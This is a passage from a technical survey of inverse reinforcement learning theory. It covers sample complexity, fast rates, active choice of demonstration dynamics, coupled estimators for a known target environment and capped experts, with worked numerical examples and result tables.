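The algorithm returns the average of all the rewards it has tried. The method works because the summed loss is convex in the reward, and step 3 moves the reward against the gradient of that loss.

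According to Theorem 4.1, every expert then has a misfit of at most ε̂, with high probability, after about K²/ε̂² rounds and with about K/ε̂² demonstrations per expert, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor K in the number of demonstrations appears because the sampling errors of K independent experts, with N demonstrations each, add up to roughly √(K/N), and this sum must stay below ε̂. The losses are nonnegative, so each is small when their sum is small. The computation is substantial, with about 80,000 reinforcement learning problems before constants for two experts and ε̂ = 0.01.

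Combining this with Theorem 3.10 bounds the transfer loss by ε̂/(ησ sin²(θ₂/2)), where θ₂ measures how different the two experts' dynamics are and η and σ are the curvature constants. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the observer sets ε̂ = ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ε, so the number of demonstrations grows like 1/sin⁴(θ₂/2). If the trolley's buttons swap effects on only 1% of presses, the guarantee requires about 3 × 10⁸ times as many demonstrations as if they swap on every press. Even at the best angle, the constants make the requirement very large. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, guaranteeing a transfer loss of 0.1 takes more than 10³⁸ trajectories per expert.

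### Why the misfit shrinks like 1/n

The factor 1/ε̂² comes from a loss that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n for one unconstrained, entropy-regularized expert when the number of steps is fixed and the reward is linear in known features.

The proof starts from a link with maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Let J(r) be the best regularized value under reward r. The min-max loss of one trajectory is J(r) minus the reward r that the trajectory collects. For every trajectory,

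J(r) − Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σ luckₜ = −τ Σ log π_r(aₜ|sₜ).

Here π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r. The term luckₜ is the value of the state reached minus the value expected before the move, including the draw of the starting state. In the one-state example with rewards 0 and 2, J is 2.13. An expert who takes the second action has a loss of 2.13 − 2 = 0.13, or −log 0.88.

Luck averages to zero, so with unlimited data the min-max problem and maximum likelihood choose the same reward, and the misfit equals τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories. In deterministic environments the two methods agree on every data set because there is no luck. In random environments they can differ when data are finite. For example, if the delivery robot stays in the bay by chance, the reward it collects changes, but the likelihood depends only on its choices. The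 min-max problem is still convex in random environments, while maximum likelihood over rewards generally is not.

The rate follows from the shape of the loss near its minimum. Sampling error shifts the expert's average feature totals by a vector e of order 1/√n. This moves the minimizer by about C⁻¹e, where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and raises the loss by about ½eᵀC⁻¹e, which is of order 1/n. The approximation is valid because C can change by only a bounded factor within a small region around the minimum, a property known as pseudo-self-concordance. Because this bound holds only near the minimum, the theorem requires a minimum number of trajectories before the rate applies.

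The average misfit is then close to d⋆/(2n), where the effective dimension d⋆ measures the variability of the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, d⋆ equals τ times the number of features. For the one-state expert and 1,000 recorded choices, the average loss is 0.0005. If the observer allows gaps up to 4, the formula in Theorem 5.1 guarantees only that the loss is below 1.37, out of a total value of 2.13, with 95% probability.

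Demonstrations can't reveal a reward change with zero curvature, and a change with low but positive curvature takes many demonstrations to measure. In the one-state problem at τ = 1, the curvature along the reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. This is 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. After 10,000 choices, the standard error of the recovered gap is 0.03 for the smaller gap and 0.12 for the larger, but the average loss is 0.00005 for both. The theorem weights reward errors by curvature, so the recovered reward can have a large error that has little effect in the training environment but causes a large loss under dynamics that are more sensitive to it.

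Theorem 4.5 shows that no estimator can improve on this rate. Even if the observer knows the reward weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, for large enough n every estimator does badly on some expert in that neighbourhood: with probability at least one half, its curvature-weighted squared error is at least a constant times τd/n. This matches the upper bound up to logarithms when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. With random dynamics, d⋆ can exceed τd, and it is open whether any efficient algorithm reaches the lower bound.

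The fast-rate theorem drops several assumptions of the 2024 analysis. Policies no longer have to visit every state a minimum share of the time, and states and actions can be continuous. The expert need not be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. When it is not, the guarantee compares the learner with the best reward in the class. The theorem still assumes a linear model and positive curvature along every combination of features, though the analysis can ignore combinations with no curvature.

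Behavioural cloning also achieves a rate of 1/n when the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in a similar number of features, so the rate alone is not a reason to prefer IRL. IRL has the advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy, or when the reward has to work in other environments.

### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Villin and colleagues extend the fast rate to an observer who chooses the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or mass of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In each of n rounds, the observer picks one dynamics from a finite set 𝒫 and records m trajectories. The observer aims to learn a reward whose largest loss over 𝒫 is small.

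The information that dynamics P provide is the curvature matrix C_P of the optimal value under P, taken at the true reward weights. It equals the average of AAᵀ divided by τ, where the vector A measures how much the expert's choices along a trajectory raised or lowered each feature total compared with its average behaviour. Let S be the sum of the information matrices of all rounds so far. After a warm-up, with high probability, the error u in the recovered weights satisfies

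uᵀSu ≤ β², with β² ≈ 40 d⋆ log(3d⋆km/(τδ))/m after k rounds.

This is an ellipsoid around the estimate, wider in directions with less information. Here d⋆ is at least τ times the number of reward directions identifiable from the set.

The information gain g(P) is the maximum of vᵀC_P v / vᵀSv over all identifiable reward changes v. It is large when behaviour under P depends on a reward change that the observer knows little about. Lemma 3.2 bounds the loss under P by g(P)β², so the dynamics to which the current reward may transfer worst are also the most useful to observe. The rule selects the P with the largest estimated gain.

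For example, suppose a round under dynamics A gives 1 unit of information about a first reward direction and 0.01 about a second, while a round under B gives 0.1 and 1. After ten rounds under A, the totals are 10 and 0.1. The gain of A is then 1/10 = 0.1, and the gain of B is 1/0.1 = 10. The rule therefore picks B for the next eleven rounds, until both totals are 11.1, and then divides the rounds between A and B.

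Early estimates of the gains can be badly wrong because the gains depend on the unknown reward, so the observer cycles through all the dynamics during the warm-up. The required warm-up length is extremely conservative. With 20 states, 5 actions, one feature per state-action pair, episodes of ten steps, τ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a set that identifies every reward direction except the constant, the condition can't hold until about 2.9 billion trajectories have been collected. Villin and colleagues treat the warm-up length as a setting and use a third of the budget.

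Theorem 3.6 shows that after the warm-up the largest gain falls roughly like d_U/k, where d_U is the number of identifiable reward directions and k is the number of active rounds. Each query with a large gain multiplies the determinant of S by a large factor, but this determinant can grow only polynomially, so only a limited number of queries can have large gains. If the warm-up takes at most half of the budget and m is not too large, the worst loss over the set is at most of order d⋆d_U/(nm), up to logarithmic factors.

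The size of 𝒫 affects only the warm-up. If the observer instead cycles through the dynamics throughout, the bound becomes d⋆|𝒫|/(nm), which is worse when 𝒫 contains more dynamics than there are identifiable directions. In the example with ten-step episodes, m can reach at least 9,900 trajectories per round before the bound stops improving, which helps if changing the environment is expensive.

For dynamics outside the set 𝒫, Theorem 3.7 adds the bias from reward directions that no environment in 𝒫 can identify. Only a better choice of 𝒫 can reduce this bias, however much data is available.

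The short form of the theorem also omits a factor that can be very large. In the full version, this factor multiplies both terms and grows exponentially with the squared episode length divided by τ and with the sine of the angle by which the new dynamics' identifiable directions deviate from those of the set. With ten-step episodes, weights of length at most 1 and an angle of only 6°, it is about 2 × 10⁹, compared with less than 3 at zero angle. The bound is therefore useful mainly for dynamics whose identifiable directions the set already covers.

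### Random dynamics and unsolvable mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the rule on the random problems described earlier, with ten available dynamics and one trajectory per round. The table gives the worst loss on unseen dynamics after 100 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. All pairs of dynamics differ strongly in the first type of training set, while the second type has both similar and dissimilar pairs.

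| Method | All pairs differ strongly | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the first round | 0.0286 | 0.1263 |
| Warm-up, then active rule | 0.0293 | 0.1363 |
| Cycling through all ten dynamics | 0.0315 | 0.1959 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 0.0332 | 0.1652 |
| One robust policy imitated across dynamics | 0.0491 | 0.2447 |

Selection makes little difference when every environment adds something new, and the rule then chooses almost as evenly as cycling. In the mixed sets, the rule mostly chooses dynamics from which rewards transfer well to most others, and the one that differs most from the rest. Cycling spends many rounds on near-duplicates and barely beats behavioural cloning from a single environment, which loses 0.2001. The theory does not predict the rule's advantage over cycling, because ten dynamics are far fewer than the identifiable directions.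 The experiments also used a variant of the rule that scores dynamics by their gain over all directions together, and Theorem 3.6 still holds for this variant.

The environment-design method picks the dynamics where the current reward is likely to perform worst. To do so, it solves a number of reinforcement learning problems proportional to the size of the set times the round number. The active rule instead reuses policies that IRL has already computed. If the observer can't wait for results between rounds, the active rule can choose every environment in advance by assuming a reward of zero.

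The maze test used 100 random layouts, each with 49 cells, five actions and three goals with rewards between 0 and 1. The active rule without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60 trajectories. All these experiments used small environments with known dynamics and experts who follow the model exactly.

The rule often selected mazes whose walls block every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and waits there, so its behavior reveals little about the other cells. Indifference is informative because, in the one-state formula, a choice between two actions provides p(1 − p) units of information about the reward gap, where p is the probability of choosing one of them.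 This is 0.25 for an indifferent expert and 0.105 for one with a gap of 2. Blocked mazes reveal nothing about the goals, so the observer needs both blocked and solvable mazes.

### A known target environment

When the observer already knows where the reward will be used, recorded transitions from that target can help them learn the reward. Hao and colleagues study this case for an unconstrained source expert. The target may differ from the source in dynamics, discount and temperature, and its data can come from any behaviour that covers the relevant states. As before, they fix the average reward under a reference policy in each state.

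Their modular estimator fits a function of states and actions to the source data, converts it into a reward, and solves the target problem with that reward. With a limited fit, the source function only approximately satisfies its Bellman equation, and the error passes directly into the reward. The coupled estimator solves the source and target equations together as one min-max problem. Near the solution, this adds a correction to the target equation, consisting of the source error converted into a reward in the same way. For example, if the fitted source value of a non-reference action is 0.1 too high, the modular reward is also 0.1 too high, and the correction subtracts 0.1.

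Theorem 5.2 shows that coupling removes this error to first order. Errors in the estimated source and target transitions still affect both methods, so coupling corrects an imperfect fit but can't replace missing data. It also solves a larger problem, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that it does better on every finite sample. Their general bound on the regret, which is the loss of the final policy in the target, shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. This is much slower than 1/n, but the bound allows general classes of value functions and does not require known dynamics.

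They tested the estimators in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The source data had 2,500 episodes of 20 steps and the target data had 25,000. The observer assumed that the reward for giving no treatment was known. The value error in the table is the mean squared error of the estimated state values in the target.

| Target temperature | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled | Value error, modular | Value error, coupled |
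|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Coupling cut the value error by a factor of 8 to 12 but lowered the regret by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, so most of the error that coupling removed was probably the same for all actions in a state. Coupling therefore helps much more with predicting outcomes in the target than with finding a good policy. The gains were largest when source data were scarce.

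### What carries over to capped experts

Only Theorem 5.1 allows a constrained expert. Algorithm 1, the fast rates, the active rule and the coupled estimator all assume an unconstrained one. The sample counts in Yue et al. (2025) are for the opposite problem, where the reward is known and the cost is unknown, and for experts without an entropy bonus.

A short derivation, which the papers do not state, closes part of the gap. An entropy-regularized expert with caps behaves like an unconstrained agent with the effective reward r − Ψξ. The observer can therefore add the k cost columns to the d reward features and treat the multipliers as unknown weights, without knowing the thresholds. The capped expert then fits the unconstrained model with d + k weights, and the 1/n rate holds for its effective reward as long as the bound on the weights is large enough to include the multipliers.

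Separating the reward from the multipliers requires positive curvature in all d + k directions, which holds exactly when no nonzero combination of features and costs is potential shaping. The delivery robot example does not meet this condition, so more demonstrations from the robot's building would improve the estimate of the effective reward but would not determine what the robot earns per shortcut.

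With several dynamics, each environment has its own multiplier, so the experts no longer share all their weights. Let C_P now be the curvature with respect to the reward itself. Where a cap on cost c binds, the information about a reward change u falls from uᵀC_P u to

min over x of (u − xc)ᵀ C_P (u − xc),

because a change in the multiplier can hide part of u. A reward change proportional to c receives no information at all. In the one-state example, each choice under a slack cap of 0.95 provides 0.105 units of information about the reward gap, while a choice under the binding cap of 3/4 provides none. An active rule that used this formula would seek out environments where the cap is slack.

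The proof of Theorem 3.6 does not cover such a rule because it requires the curvature to change gradually with the reward, and the information drops abruptly when a cap starts to bind. With the cap at 3/4, the information is 0.19 for gaps just below 1.10 and zero just above.
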